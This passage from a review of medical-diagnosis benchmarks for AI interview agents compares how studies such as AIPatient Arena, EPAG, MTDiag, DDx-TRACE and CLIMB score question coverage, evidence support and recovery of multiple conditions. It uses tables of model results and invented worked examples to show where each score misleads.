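The models scored highest on questioning skill and lowest on coverage. The score for questioning skill covers only the questions an agent asked, so fifteen clear, polite and well-ordered questions can earn nearly full marks even if none of them is about past illnesses.

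That is roughly what happened. The last two columns below give the share of consultations in which the grader found the failure.

| Model | Questioning skill | Information coverage | Past medical history omitted | Uncertain answers left unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.80 | 3.02 | 63% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4.91 | 2.98 | 67% | 99% |
| Baichuan-M2 | 4.81 | 2.98 | 69% | 98% |
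| GPT-5 | 4.95 | 2.89 | 87% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.85 | 2.85 | 66% | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.98 | 2.77 | 83% | 99% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 4.43 | 2.74 | 62% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 4.87 | 2.71 | 66% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.60 | 2.53 | 84% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.99 | 2.48 | 93% | 90% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4.82 | 2.42 | 69% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.81 | 2.08 | 95% | 98% |

GPT-5.5 had the best questioning score but omitted the past medical history in 93% of its consultations. It also had the best overall score, 3.76, because coverage makes up only a tenth of the total, while diagnosis and medication together make up nearly half. Niu and colleagues repeated the test on 119 published case reports and on 67 inpatient records from a Chinese hospital, mostly of adolescents in psychological care. GPT-5.5 came first both times, even though its coverage score on the Chinese records was 1.44, the lowest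 of any model.

Even agents with similar coverage scores can miss different evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored almost the same, but GPT-5 omitted past history much more often, so it must have lost fewer points elsewhere.

Some of the omissions probably come from the setup. The prompt listed medical history and allergies among the fields of the final record but never instructed the models to ask about them, and it called for concise questions within a strict limit. The rates for uncertain answers should be interpreted more cautiously. The grader required a follow-up within three turns whenever a patient said "I don't know", but if the patient doesn't know because the hospital record contains nothing on the subject, a follow-up wastes one of the 15 questions. Niu and colleagues don't report how many of the uncertain answers a follow-up could have resolved.

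The grader also marked whether each conversation contained enough evidence to support at least one of the correct diagnoses. Depending on the model, 298 to 332 consultations passed, or roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. On the 190 cases that passed for all twelve models, scores for diagnosis and reasoning were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher than on all cases, with GPT-5.5 rising from 3.55 to 3.81. Medication scores hardly changed. Missing information therefore seems to explain only a small part of the weak diagnostic scores. Even that part may be overstated, because cases in which all twelve models gathered enough evidence are probably easier to diagnose.

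### Why satisfied experts prove little

All of these scores are based on GPT-5's grading, which Niu and colleagues checked with 20 medical experts. The experts reviewed 120 consultations, 30 each from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and MedGemma, with five experts assigned to each model. They saw GPT-5's assessment beside the dialogue and rated how well it matched their own judgment. Median ratings were between 4.20 and 4.95 out of 5.

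This is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the experts never scored the consultations themselves. Someone who reads a plausible assessment first tends to accept it, and omissions are especially easy to miss. If GPT-5's report didn't mention that the agent never asked about allergies, an expert reading it might not notice the omission. The researchers didn't include deliberately wrong assessments to test whether the experts would reject them. Each group also saw only one model's consultations, so the ratings can't show whether the models are ranked correctly.

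Niu and colleagues' sample report illustrates the risk. For coverage, it lists one major omission (allergies) and three minor ones (family history, social history and mental status). The published rules deduct 2.5 points for these, which should leave a score of 2.5, but the printed score is 2.0. The report may have failed to list another omission, or the grader may have made an arithmetic error. An expert who agreed with the comments could easily have rated the assessment highly without checking the arithmetic.

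A stronger test would compare GPT-5's scores with those of clinicians who scored the same transcripts without seeing GPT-5's assessment. Niu and colleagues leave a formal analysis of agreement to future work.

### When more history doesn't help

*AIPatient Arena* compares coverage with diagnosis after interviews of limited length. Seo and colleagues also tested the effect of longer interviews. Their benchmark, EPAG, has 520 invented patients, 20 for each disease. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the patient profiles, and clinicians reviewed them. The agent starts with the patient's age, sex, height, weight and chief complaint. Each turn, it asks a multiple-choice question, and the simulated patient picks from the answers.

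A program then splits the answers into single facts. If the agent offers shortness of breath, a racing heart, cold sweats, dizziness and nausea, and the patient picks only shortness of breath, the result is one positive finding and four negative ones. Another program compares each fact with the guideline list for the patient's disease. A match earns one point, or two in the weighted version if clinicians rated the feature highly important. Finally, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the history and names a disease.

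The result is a count, so it doesn't show what percentage of the guideline the agent covered. Longer menus can also raise it, since each relevant option the patient doesn't select can earn a point.

After five turns, GPT-4.1 had the highest unweighted score of the eleven models, 4.82, and Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest, 3.74. Human clinicians using the same interface scored 4.35, below all seven proprietary models and above the four open ones. GPT-4o-mini correctly diagnosed the disease from 74.6% of GPT-4.1's histories and 68.2% of the clinicians'. Models that collected more guideline facts generally produced more useful histories, with a correlation of about 0.9 across the eleven models, calculated from the published scores.

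When Seo and colleagues extended the interviews from five turns to nine, the agents collected more history, but their diagnostic accuracy did not rise. In one example, MedGemma-4B interviewed a patient with acute kidney injury who had pain in the side and was passing less urine. The model gave the correct diagnosis after five questions, but changed it to a kidney stone after a sixth question established that the pain was 7 out of 10.

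Seo and colleagues suggest that the extra fact drew attention away from the rest of the history. That is plausible, but severe pain in the side is evidence for a stone, and a better diagnostician might have given it less weight. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new, so a stronger one might make better use of a longer history. The result shows only that extra coverage can be worthless to a particular model.

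Asking about many symptoms is also different from asking about one in depth. When the three Qwen2.5 models conducted the interviews in Korean, they asked about a wider range of symptoms and scored higher against the guidelines. In English, they asked repeated follow-up questions about a single symptom and scored lower, but their histories led to more correct diagnoses. A list that gives credit for "headache" once does not reward an agent for finding out when the headache began, what makes it worse and how it has changed.

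### Capping the number of questions

If extra questions carry no penalty, an agent can raise its recall by asking about everything. A limit forces it to choose which questions to ask. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026) allowed the models at most 20 questions, each about one item, and told them to start with the most important. They wrote ten cases of stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played every patient in Japanese and scored the results. Half the points were for taking the history and half for the tests and treatment that followed.

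The team tested nine models in October 2025 and nine newer ones in June 2026. The average history score rose from 42% in the older group to 66% in the newer one. Claude Fable 5 scored highest (87.0%), followed by Claude Opus 4.7 (76.2%), GLM-5.2 (71.6%) and GPT-5.5 (71.4%).

In the eight cases that were not emergencies, models that asked more questions tended to take better histories (r = 0.648, p = 0.007). This analysis covers 16 models and excludes GPT-5 and o3, whose records were incomplete. Masuda and colleagues note that Gemini 3.1 Pro asked few questions and apparently settled on a diagnosis too early. But Qwen3-Max used all 20 questions in every case and scored only 61.0%, and Kimi K2.6 averaged 16.5 questions and scored 52.5%. The number of questions accounts for about 42% of the variation in history-taking between models, and some of that may reflect better models being more thorough.

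Even with the cap, an agent can still gain by asking more questions until it reaches 20. To measure how well agents choose their questions, an evaluator could run the same cases with limits of 5, 10 and 20 questions, or plot recall after each question. An agent that asks about the decisive findings first will score higher early on, even if every agent ends up with the same total.

The right number of questions depends on how urgent the patient's condition is. In one case, a man in his 60s has just had a stroke and may need a drug to dissolve the clot. The scoring rewards an agent for ending the interview promptly once it has the essential information, whereas a plain coverage score would reward it for delaying treatment to ask about family history.

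The evidence from this benchmark has some weaknesses. Each model attempted each case only once, and the same doctor, who knew which model was which, answered the questions and graded the histories. The prompt also told the models to always ask about past illnesses, medication, allergies, smoking and alcohol. The history score therefore partly measures whether a model follows instructions, and it can't be compared directly with the coverage scores in *AIPatient Arena*, whose prompt contained no such instruction.

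### Reading a coverage score

Coverage is most informative when it is low and the missing findings are important. An agent that never asked about the jaw, the scalp or the eyesight had no grounds to exclude giant cell arteritis, however good its final answer. An evaluator should mark the few findings that an agent must ask about in each case and report their coverage separately, because an average over 16 guideline items can be high even when the most important one is missing.

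An agent may also score low because it missed information that the diagnosis didn't require. In *AIPatient Arena*, most consultations contained enough evidence for a correct diagnosis, even though no model's average coverage score was much above 3 out of 5. Some of the missing information, such as allergies, matters mainly for treatment.

High coverage is harder to interpret. Across individual consultations, Niu and colleagues found almost no relationship between any two of their eight scores, including coverage and diagnosis. Every correlation was below 0.13 in absolute value. They conclude that the scores measure different abilities, but GPT-5's grades may instead be too noisy for a relationship to show up. EPAG's strong correlation is consistent with that explanation, because EPAG compares averages over hundreds of patients, where most of the noise cancels out.

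Even a perfectly measured coverage score leaves open whether the agent then used the evidence.

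## Scoring whether the evidence supports the conclusion

To catch both lucky guesses and conclusions that ignore the evidence, an evaluator has to score the questions and the diagnosis together. *MTDiag* does this with an adapted version of a 2023 score.

### The reliability score

Macherla, Luo and colleagues (2023) built the English doctor-patient dialogues in *MDDial* by filling sentence templates from structured records of 12 diseases and 118 symptoms. Earlier studies had scored the diagnosis and the symptom questions separately or added the two scores together. Macherla and colleagues objected that neither method checks whether the diagnosis follows from the symptoms, as it should. Their reliability score gives a dialogue 1 if the diagnosis is correct and a symptom score reaches a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise.

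The symptom score depends on the length of the interview. N_gold is the number of sentences in the reference dialogue and N_pred is the number in the agent's dialogue.

- C = min(N_gold, N_pred) / max(N_gold, N_pred)
- Symptom score = (C / N_pred) × number of relevant symptoms the agent asked about

C equals 1 when the agent's dialogue is as long as the reference dialogue, and decreases as their lengths diverge. A symptom counts as relevant if it is associated with the disease anywhere in the dataset, even if this patient doesn't have it. An older metric gave credit only for asking about symptoms the patient had, even when other questions were sensible.

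Macherla and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and DialoGPT, and tested them on 237 dialogues. GPT-2's accuracy was 0.287 and DialoGPT's was 0.475. At *t* = 0.5, both models had reliability scores below 0.2, so more than half of DialoGPT's correct diagnoses missed the threshold. The models are now only of historical interest, but DialoGPT's results on dialogues with new, separately written templates still show why accuracy isn't enough. Its accuracy barely changed (0.488), while its symptom score fell from 0.309 to 0.241.

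### Thoroughness and speed in one number

In the invented case of agents A, B and C, the disease has six relevant findings. Suppose all three agents name the right disease, the reference interview has six questions, and only questions count toward length.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked (N_pred) | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Relevant findings covered | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
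| C | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Symptom score | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Credit at *t* = 0.5 | Yes | No | No |

Only A gets credit. C covered everything and still ranks below B, which stopped after two questions.

The formula scores short and long interviews differently. For interviews of up to N_gold questions, the score is the number of relevant findings covered divided by N_gold. Irrelevant questions don't lower the score in that range. If N_gold is 6, an agent that stops after three relevant questions scores 0.5, and so does one that also asks three irrelevant questions.

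When N_pred exceeds N_gold, the score becomes N_gold times the number of relevant findings, divided by the square of N_pred. An agent that has covered five of the six findings after six questions scores 0.83. If its seventh question reveals the last finding, its score drops to 0.73. An agent that needs nine questions to cover all six findings scores 0.44 and gets no credit at *t* = 0.5.

The score also depends on how thorough the reference doctor was. Some dialogues in *MDDial* last a single turn, so N_gold is 1 and an agent that asks five relevant questions scores 0.2.

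The score mixes sufficiency (whether the agent gathered enough evidence) with efficiency (how few questions it needed). A low score could therefore mean that the agent asked too little or too much, and these problems need opposite fixes.

### Reporting the two separately

Evaluators can fix this by basing credit on sufficiency alone and reporting efficiency separately. In the example, they could give credit for a correct diagnosis if the agent covered at least half of the relevant findings. A and C would then pass, and B would fail. The report would also list how many questions A, B and C asked (5, 2 and 12) and how many of those were irrelevant (1, 0 and 6), so readers can decide whether C's twelve questions are too many for the setting.

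*DDx-TRACE* (2026) tests vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on difficult neuroradiology cases. The model starts with a short history and requests scans one at a time. At least two physicians labeled each scan in a case as essential, optional or unnecessary. A diagnosis counts as clinically supported only if it is sufficiently correct and the model has obtained every essential scan. The paper separately reports the share of obtained scans that were optional and the share of requests that matched nothing in the file.

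| Model | Essential scans obtained | Scans requested per case | Requests that matched nothing | Cases with a supported diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77% | 3.7 | 23% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 2.9 | 14% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 3.4 | 23% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 3.4 | 27% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43% | 1.5 | 10% | 3.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 58% | 4.7 | 54% | 2.6% |

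Like agent B, GPT-5.4 Mini made very few requests, so it wasted the fewest of any model. MedGemma 27B requested three times as many scans, but more than half of its requests matched nothing. The two models have nearly the same rate of supported diagnoses, and a single combined score could easily hide how differently they fail.

Even the best model reached a supported diagnosis in fewer than a third of cases. That figure may slightly overstate performance, because *DDx-TRACE* counts a case if the model met both conditions at any turn, even if it later changed its diagnosis. But the criterion is also strict, because a model fails a case if it misses one essential scan, and the physicians often disagreed about whether a scan was essential or optional. The benchmark involves imaging requests rather than interviews, but the same measures would work for questions to a patient.

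Qiao and colleagues average their results rather than applying a threshold, so a good diagnosis can make up for missing evidence. When they added checks on the consultation process to static accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 0.76 to 0.64 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.55 to 0.39. Their benchmark also separately penalizes redundant questions, although its completeness score already rewards speed, so a long interview can lose points twice.

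### What MTDiag adds

Chouayfati and colleagues keep the reliability score and add frequency weights, a veto and two warning flags. They haven't yet run these on a set of models, so the error rates are unknown. Working through a few cases by hand reveals several problems.

**Frequency weights** change what a threshold means, because each relevant symptom counts for its weight instead of 1. In the invented case, the six weights add up to 3, so a perfect interview of six relevant questions scores 0.5. Agent A's score drops to 0.42, and it loses its credit at *t* = 0.5. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of questions would restore a scale from 0 to 1.

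Outside the computer-generated cases, Chouayfati and colleagues suggest setting N_gold to the number of symptoms listed for the true disease. If a disease has 40 listed symptoms and the agent may ask only 20 questions about one symptom each, even a perfect agent can't score above 0.5 on the unweighted version. Agents can also exploit the formula, because it counts the symptoms in a question but measures length in turns. An agent that asks about all six relevant symptoms in one long question scores 1.0 on the unweighted version. Counting findings rather than turns prevents this.

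Doctors call a symptom a *sine qua non* of a disease if a patient can't have the disease without it. Chouayfati and colleagues propose vetoing a diagnosis, even a correct one, if the agent never elicited a *sine qua non* of that disease.

The program should search the whole transcript for the finding. If it looks only at the agent's questions, the veto raises a false alarm when the patient mentioned the symptom unprompted. That may happen often, since a symptom that every patient with a disease has, such as pain or stiffness in polymyalgia rheumatica, is often the one that brings them to the doctor.

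The veto also misses many unsupported diagnoses. Giant cell arteritis has no single symptom that every patient reports, so an agent that is told only "headache for three weeks" and guesses the disease passes. An agent can also ask about a necessary symptom, be told "no", and make the diagnosis anyway. A veto that checks only for omitted questions won't catch this, though it is a worse error than not asking.

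Chouayfati and colleagues apply similar reasoning to pathognomonic symptoms, which are sufficient to confirm a disease. They count an error when the agent never asks about such a symptom or fails to recognize it. Failing to ask is weaker grounds for rejecting a diagnosis, because patients can have the disease without the symptom and the agent may have enough other evidence.

Chouayfati and colleagues define the anchoring flag in two ways. In the main text, it applies when all the agent's questions fit a single *incorrect* diagnosis. In the appendix, it applies when the questions fit any single candidate diagnosis and the agent explores no plausible alternative.

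The appendix version could flag the good headache dialogue, because all the agent's questions fit giant cell arteritis. Visual changes can also occur in migraine, so the outcome depends on whether asking about a symptom that two diseases share counts as exploring both.

The main-text version does not flag that dialogue because the diagnosis is correct. For the same reason, when the patient really has giant cell arteritis, it misses an agent that fixes on that diagnosis for every headache. Either version can miss an anchored agent that adds one token question about something else, such as fever. Either version can also miss the bad headache dialogue if the program can't match "screen time" to an entry in its symptom list. Neither version detects an agent that asks a good range of questions and then ignores the answers.

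A graded measure would be harder to game. For each question, a grader could mark whether the answer would help distinguish the agent's leading hypothesis from at least one serious alternative. In the headache dialogues, the question about jaw pain would meet this criterion, but not the one about stress.

The **premature-closure flag** applies when the agent commits to a diagnosis before its questions have covered a set share of the evidence, weighted by frequency. It can raise a false alarm in an emergency, when a few answers justify acting at once. It can also miss real failures. Agent A, with a weighted recall of 83%, would pass most cutoffs even if one of the two rare findings it missed would have settled the diagnosis.

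The flag also covers only one meaning of premature closure. Because it counts findings, it can't detect when an agent gathers plenty of evidence but never considers a reasonable alternative diagnosis.

For now, these flags are best used to choose which transcripts a clinician should read. Before publishing them as rates, an evaluator should have clinicians label a sample of transcripts for anchoring and premature closure. The sample should include some unflagged transcripts, because otherwise the evaluator can't find the cases the flags missed.

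### Choosing a threshold

Nobody has established how much evidence an agent must gather before it may commit to a diagnosis. Chouayfati and colleagues acknowledge this about the premature-closure flag. They let each user set the cutoff and leave the study of different cutoffs to later work.

The choice can decide which agent wins. The table shows which of the three agents get credit at different thresholds.

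| Threshold | Original symptom score | Share of relevant findings covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 0.3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | A | A, C |
| 0.7 | None | C |

If an evaluator reports reliability only at a threshold of 0.5, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that choice. Macherla and colleagues avoided this by plotting reliability at every threshold. At *t* = 0 the symptom score doesn't matter, so the curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as the threshold rises. DialoGPT started well ahead of GPT-2, but its lead disappeared at high thresholds, where a correct diagnosis counted only if the questioning was also highly relevant. The two models differed more in naming diseases than in asking relevant questions.

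A good report would include the whole curve and its values at two or three thresholds chosen before the test. If two agents' curves cross, the evaluator should say where, because neither agent is better at every threshold. The evaluator should also examine any steep drop between neighboring thresholds. With six findings per case, coverage can take only seven values, so a small change in the threshold can reclassify many interviews at once.

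The same percentage also represents different numbers of findings for different diseases. Half of the evidence is two findings for a disease with four on its list and eight for a disease with 16.

*DDx-TRACE* avoids a percentage cutoff by requiring every item on a short list of essentials. This moves the judgment from choosing a cutoff to choosing the list. Clinicians can debate whether a particular scan is essential more productively than whether the cutoff should be 0.5 or 0.6.

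*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) instead marks the earliest turn at which the accumulated evidence is enough to identify the correct diagnosis among ten candidates. The models it tested sometimes submitted a wrong diagnosis before that turn. When given the evidence up to the marked turn, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of those cases, depending on the model. This suggests that the marks are at least partly valid, though in the remaining cases the evidence still wasn't enough for the model.

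A marked turn is harder to use in a free interview, where each agent gathers evidence in its own order. Clinicians would have to mark sets of findings instead. For giant cell arteritis, they might accept either jaw pain with visual changes or scalp tenderness with a thickened artery as enough for a strong suspicion. The standard also depends on the candidate diseases. Evidence that is enough to pick one disease from ten may not be enough when the agent has to consider every cause of headache.

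### What the answers were

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the reliability score is limited because it is based only on what the agent asked, not on what the patient answered.

Suppose an agent asks about jaw pain, scalp tenderness and vision problems, and the patient reports none of them. The agent diagnoses giant cell arteritis anyway, and the patient does have it. This interview gets a high reliability score because the questions were relevant and the diagnosis was correct, even though the answers counted against the diagnosis and the agent was right by luck.

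Ruling out other diseases doesn't earn credit either, because the score's list covers only the true disease. In a long interview, questions that exclude other diseases lower the score. If agent A had asked three more such questions, its score would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.38, and it would have lost its credit at *t* = 0.5. Adding the distinguishing findings to the list helps, but the score still wouldn't show whether the answers ruled out the other diseases.

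The reliability score can distinguish some lucky guesses from sound diagnoses. But like accuracy, it gives every wrong diagnosis a zero, so it can't separate reasonable errors from unreasonable ones.

### An evidence audit

Judging whether the evidence supports a diagnosis requires comparing the diagnosis with the answers in the transcript. An evidence audit does this in a fixed format. The auditor takes a list of criteria for the agent's diagnosis and its main alternatives, and marks each criterion as present, denied, unclear or not assessed. The auditor then lists the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence for each diagnosis.

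Here is a short audit of the two headache dialogues:

| Criterion | Agent that diagnosed giant cell arteritis | Agent that diagnosed tension-type headache |
|---|---|---|
| Headache for three weeks | Present | Present |
| Scalp tenderness | Present | Not assessed |
| Jaw pain on chewing | Present | Not assessed |
| Visual changes | Present | Not assessed |
| Nausea or sensitivity to light | Not assessed | Not assessed |
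| Imaging or biopsy | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| What the evidence supports | Strong suspicion and urgent referral | No specific diagnosis |

If the second patient had denied jaw pain, scalp tenderness and visual changes, a tension-type headache would have been a more reasonable suggestion. But the agent had no evidence against the dangerous alternative. "Unclear" covers answers such as "I'm not sure what that is".

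The audit also detects that the agent in the good interview overstated its conclusion by giving a definite diagnosis. A grader who only checks the diagnosis against the answer key would miss this.

Mohammadi and colleagues use a similar format in PsyDARA, an AI agent that reads a completed psychiatric interview and writes a report for an expert to review. It is one half of a system called PsyCIDRA, whose other half conducts the interview. The report begins with an assessment of whether the data are sufficient and a summary of the problem. It then lists the clinical evidence, with the state, source, timeframe and diagnostic relevance of each finding. Next, it covers alternative explanations and then ranks the candidate diagnoses, with the supporting evidence, contradictory evidence and unresolved requirements for each. The conclusion comes last and contains between zero and three diagnoses.

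One recorded report concerns a simulated patient who had spent more than seven years checking, ordering and washing things. PsyDARA marked the rituals as present, a possible head injury as unclear, and nightmares about an accident as denied. It also noted that the interviewer hadn't assessed substance use.

| Candidate | Supporting evidence | Conflicting evidence | Missing evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
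| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Distressing rituals that bring brief relief | None found | Time spent each day; substance, medication and neurological causes | High |
| A similar syndrome with another medical cause | Symptoms worsened after an accident | Symptoms began before the accident; no confirmed brain injury | Neurological examination, scans and records | Low |
| Personality disorder | Long-standing perfectionism and apparent rigidity | Patient resists the rituals | How the patient functions apart from the compulsions | Low |

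PsyDARA chose obsessive-compulsive disorder but gave it only moderate confidence because other causes remained possible. Its report also gives reasons for ranking those causes lower, which the reliability score does not take into account. For example, the accident was an unlikely cause because the symptoms began before it.

PsyDARA is designed to write the evidence before the conclusion. A language model generates text in order, so its conclusion can draw on the evidence it has already written, though this isn't guaranteed. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that a structured report doesn't establish a faithful explanation, so the listed evidence may be a plausible justification rather than what led the model to its answer.

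An evaluator therefore shouldn't accept an agent's own report as the audit. A separate grader should work from the transcript, cite the line behind every mark, and check whether any evidence in the agent's report is missing from the conversation. The grader shouldn't know the true diagnosis at this stage, because a correct answer makes thin evidence look stronger. Once the grader has decided whether the conclusion is supported, the evaluator can compare it with the answer key and count all four outcomes:

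| Invented results for 100 cases | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Sound diagnoses | 60 | 40 |
| Lucky guesses | 10 | 30 |
| Reasonable errors | 20 | 5 |
| Unreasonable errors | 10 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Supported conclusions | 80% | 45% |

The two agents are equally accurate, but Y's conclusions go beyond its evidence in more than half of the cases.

Deciding how much evidence is enough still takes judgment, and experts don't always agree. In the PsyCIDRA study, two psychologists with the same guidance disagreed on the main conclusion for 21 of 101 transcripts. At least two graders should audit a sample independently, and the evaluator should report how often they differ. An audit makes disagreements easier to resolve because the graders can see whether they interpreted an answer differently or gave it different weight.

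Independent graders can still agree while missing the same important evidence. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that this could happen in their study, because their experts and their diagnostic agent both depended on what the interviewer had elicited. A list of criteria helps by prompting the grader to look for questions that the agent never asked. But the grader can mark a criterion "not assessed" only if it is on the list, and a list limited to one disease and the usual alternative diagnoses won't include the symptoms of a second illness that nobody suspected.

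## Checking whether the conclusion covers every condition and serious alternative

A diagnosis can be correct and well supported and still leave the patient with an untreated disease. Suppose the patient with giant cell arteritis also has undiagnosed diabetes. An agent that reports a strong suspicion of arteritis passes every check described so far, but the steroids for the arteritis will raise the patient's blood sugar, and nobody will be monitoring it. A conclusion can also be incomplete for a patient with only one disease, if the agent names the most likely explanation but leaves out a dangerous one that still fits the findings.

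These omissions need different scores. A list of co-occurring conditions should include only those the patient has, so every wrong entry is an error. A differential diagnosis is a list of diseases that could each explain the findings, and a good one usually contains several the patient turns out not to have.

### Two scores for a set of conditions

**Exact-set recovery** is 1 if the agent names all of the patient's conditions and no others, and 0 otherwise. **Jaccard overlap** is the number of conditions in both the agent's answer and the patient's actual conditions, divided by the number in either. If the patient has A and B and the agent answers A and C, exact-set recovery is 0 and Jaccard overlap is 1/3.

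| Answer when the truth is {A, B} | Exact set | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 2/3 |
| {A} | 0 | 1/2 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0 | 1/2 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 1/3 |

If a patient has conditions A and B, the answers {A} and {A, B, C, D} get the same overlap score, although the first misses B and the second adds two conditions the patient doesn't have. An evaluator should therefore also report recall and precision for conditions.

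### CLIMB: patients with one to four conditions

Kesmen and colleagues built *CLIMB* to measure this kind of incompleteness. Its cases come from DDXPlus and from ePOCT+, a decision algorithm for assessing sick children in primary care. The generator picks a first condition according to how common it is, then adds others, favoring those that tend to occur together. It merges the findings of all the conditions and starts again if the findings contradict each other or any condition has no finding of its own. It then adds one or two unrelated complaints, because real patients have those too.

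Each source supplies 800 cases, 200 each with one, two, three and four conditions. Six models interviewed the simulated patients, with at most 20 question turns each. The prompt contained a list of the candidate conditions, a warning that the patient might have more than one, and an instruction to keep investigating after finding the first.

| Model | DDXPlus: exact set | DDXPlus: Jaccard | ePOCT+: exact set | ePOCT+: Jaccard |
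|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8% | 0.29 | 8% | 0.30 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 8% | 0.32 | 10% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 6% | 0.27 | 6% | 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2% | 0.24 | 5% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2% | 0.25 | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4 | 1% | 0.24 | 7% | 0.31 |

No model named the exact set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews, and patients with a single condition account for much of that. On DDXPlus, GPT-5.6 got 27% of one-condition patients exactly right, 6% of those with two, and almost none with three or four. The 27% is low mainly because models often named wrong diseases as well as the right one, giving about two diagnoses in total per one-condition patient. Averaged over the six models, recall in the DDXPlus interviews fell from 70% for patients with one condition to 32% for those with four, while precision stayed near 35%.

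Many benchmarks would not show this decline. If an agent gets credit for naming any one of a patient's conditions, its score rises with the number of conditions, because more answers count as correct.

The full records contain enough information to identify every condition in most of these cases. Kesmen and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on about 80,000 generated DDXPlus cases. Given the full record, it identified the exact set of conditions for 91% of patients with two conditions and 79% of those with four. The best language model did so for 23% and 2.5%, using the same records. The classifier had learned patterns specific to this case generator, so its score doesn't indicate how well a physician would do.

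### Against a decision tree

Kesmen and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 on a narrower set of 336 patients with respiratory diseases to find out at what stage it misses the second condition. Half the patients had one disease and half had two, and each two-disease patient had a one-disease counterpart with the same opening complaint. GPT-5.6 chose its questions from a menu of 49, and a program looked up the answers, which ruled out errors by a simulated patient.

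The baseline was a decision tree fitted to other patients from the same generator. At every step, the tree selects the menu question that most reduces uncertainty about the patient's set of diseases. It recovered the exact set for 92.9% of patients with one disease and 81.5% of those with two, compared with 35.7% and 17.3% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also used all 20 questions in nearly every interview, while the tree needed about ten for patients with one disease and seven or eight for those with two.

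The researchers measured the information gained from each question in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. When both were compared over the number of questions the tree asked, the tree gained an average of 0.42 bits per question for patients with one disease and 0.53 for those with two, while GPT-5.6 gained 0.27 and 0.26. When a second disease changed the answers, the tree asked different questions, whereas GPT-5.6 mostly kept to similar ones.

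Weak questions explain only part of the gap. The table compares how GPT-5.6 and a fixed statistical classifier diagnosed the patients from the same answers.

| Answers from | Diagnosis by | Exact set, one disease | Exact set, two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | GPT-5.6 | 33% | 14% |
| Tree's questions | GPT-5.6 | 47% | 23% |
| Full record | GPT-5.6 | 42% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6's questions | Classifier | 74% | 46% |
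| Tree's questions | Classifier | 89% | 73% |
| Full record | Classifier | 86% | 79% |

The tree's questions helped both readers, but GPT-5.6 still missed about three-quarters of the two-disease sets even with the entire record. Some of this shortfall reflects an unfair comparison, because the tree and the classifier were both trained on thousands of patients from this generator, while GPT-5.6 had only its general medical knowledge.

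### Which condition goes missing

The generator normally opens a DDXPlus case with the more severe disease, so a model that favors the opening complaint could be prioritizing the greater danger. Kesmen and colleagues controlled for this by creating 195 patients, each with two equally severe conditions. Each patient had two interviews, one opening with findings from each condition.

GPT-5.6 named the condition that opened the interview 65% of the time and the other condition 32% of the time. It named both in only 17% of interviews. Gemma-4 showed a smaller gap, 58% against 41%. This gap shows anchoring, and an evaluator can measure it without judging any individual question. Other evaluations can easily copy the design by running every two-condition case twice, opening with a different condition each time, and reporting recall separately for the opening condition and the other one.

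A further experiment tested the effect of opening the interview with symptoms that both diseases share. For 97 patients, the interview began with one finding of disease A, followed by two symptoms that either only A explained or both A and B explained. GPT-5.6 named B in 51% of interviews with the shared symptoms, compared with 37% when only A explained the symptoms. The share of interviews in which it named both diseases rose only from 27% to 32%, which could be due to chance. More than half of the increase for B came from interviews in which the model named B instead of A.

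### Asking more questions

A longer interview might catch a missed condition. In the free-text interviews on DDXPlus, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven questions. To extend these interviews, Kesmen and colleagues deleted the model's diagnosis from the conversation and told it to keep asking, up to the limit of 20 questions. After every answer, a separate call to the same model listed the diagnoses supported by the transcript so far.

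After 20 questions, those lists contained on average 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, 1.4 for patients with three and 1.9 for patients with four. Most of the diagnoses added during the extra questions were wrong, and Jaccard overlap did not rise. Four other models had similar results. For patients with one condition, the share of lists that were exactly right fell from 25% after three questions to 15% at the end.

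Telling the agent to ask more questions is therefore a poor remedy for this failure. In the respiratory experiment, the classifier recovered 17% of the two-disease sets from the answers to GPT-5.6's first eight questions and 46% from the answers to all 20, so the later questions did yield useful evidence. GPT-5.6 itself recovered only 14% from the same 20 answers, which suggests that it made poor use of the evidence it had collected. It might work better to have the agent list the findings that its leading diagnosis doesn't explain and ask about those, though this experiment didn't test that.

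The simulated patient may also have contributed to some of the wrong diagnoses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash played the patient in all the free-text interviews. It correctly answered 83% of the 30 questions in a screening test about symptoms the patient didn't have.

Other limits apply to *CLIMB* as a whole:

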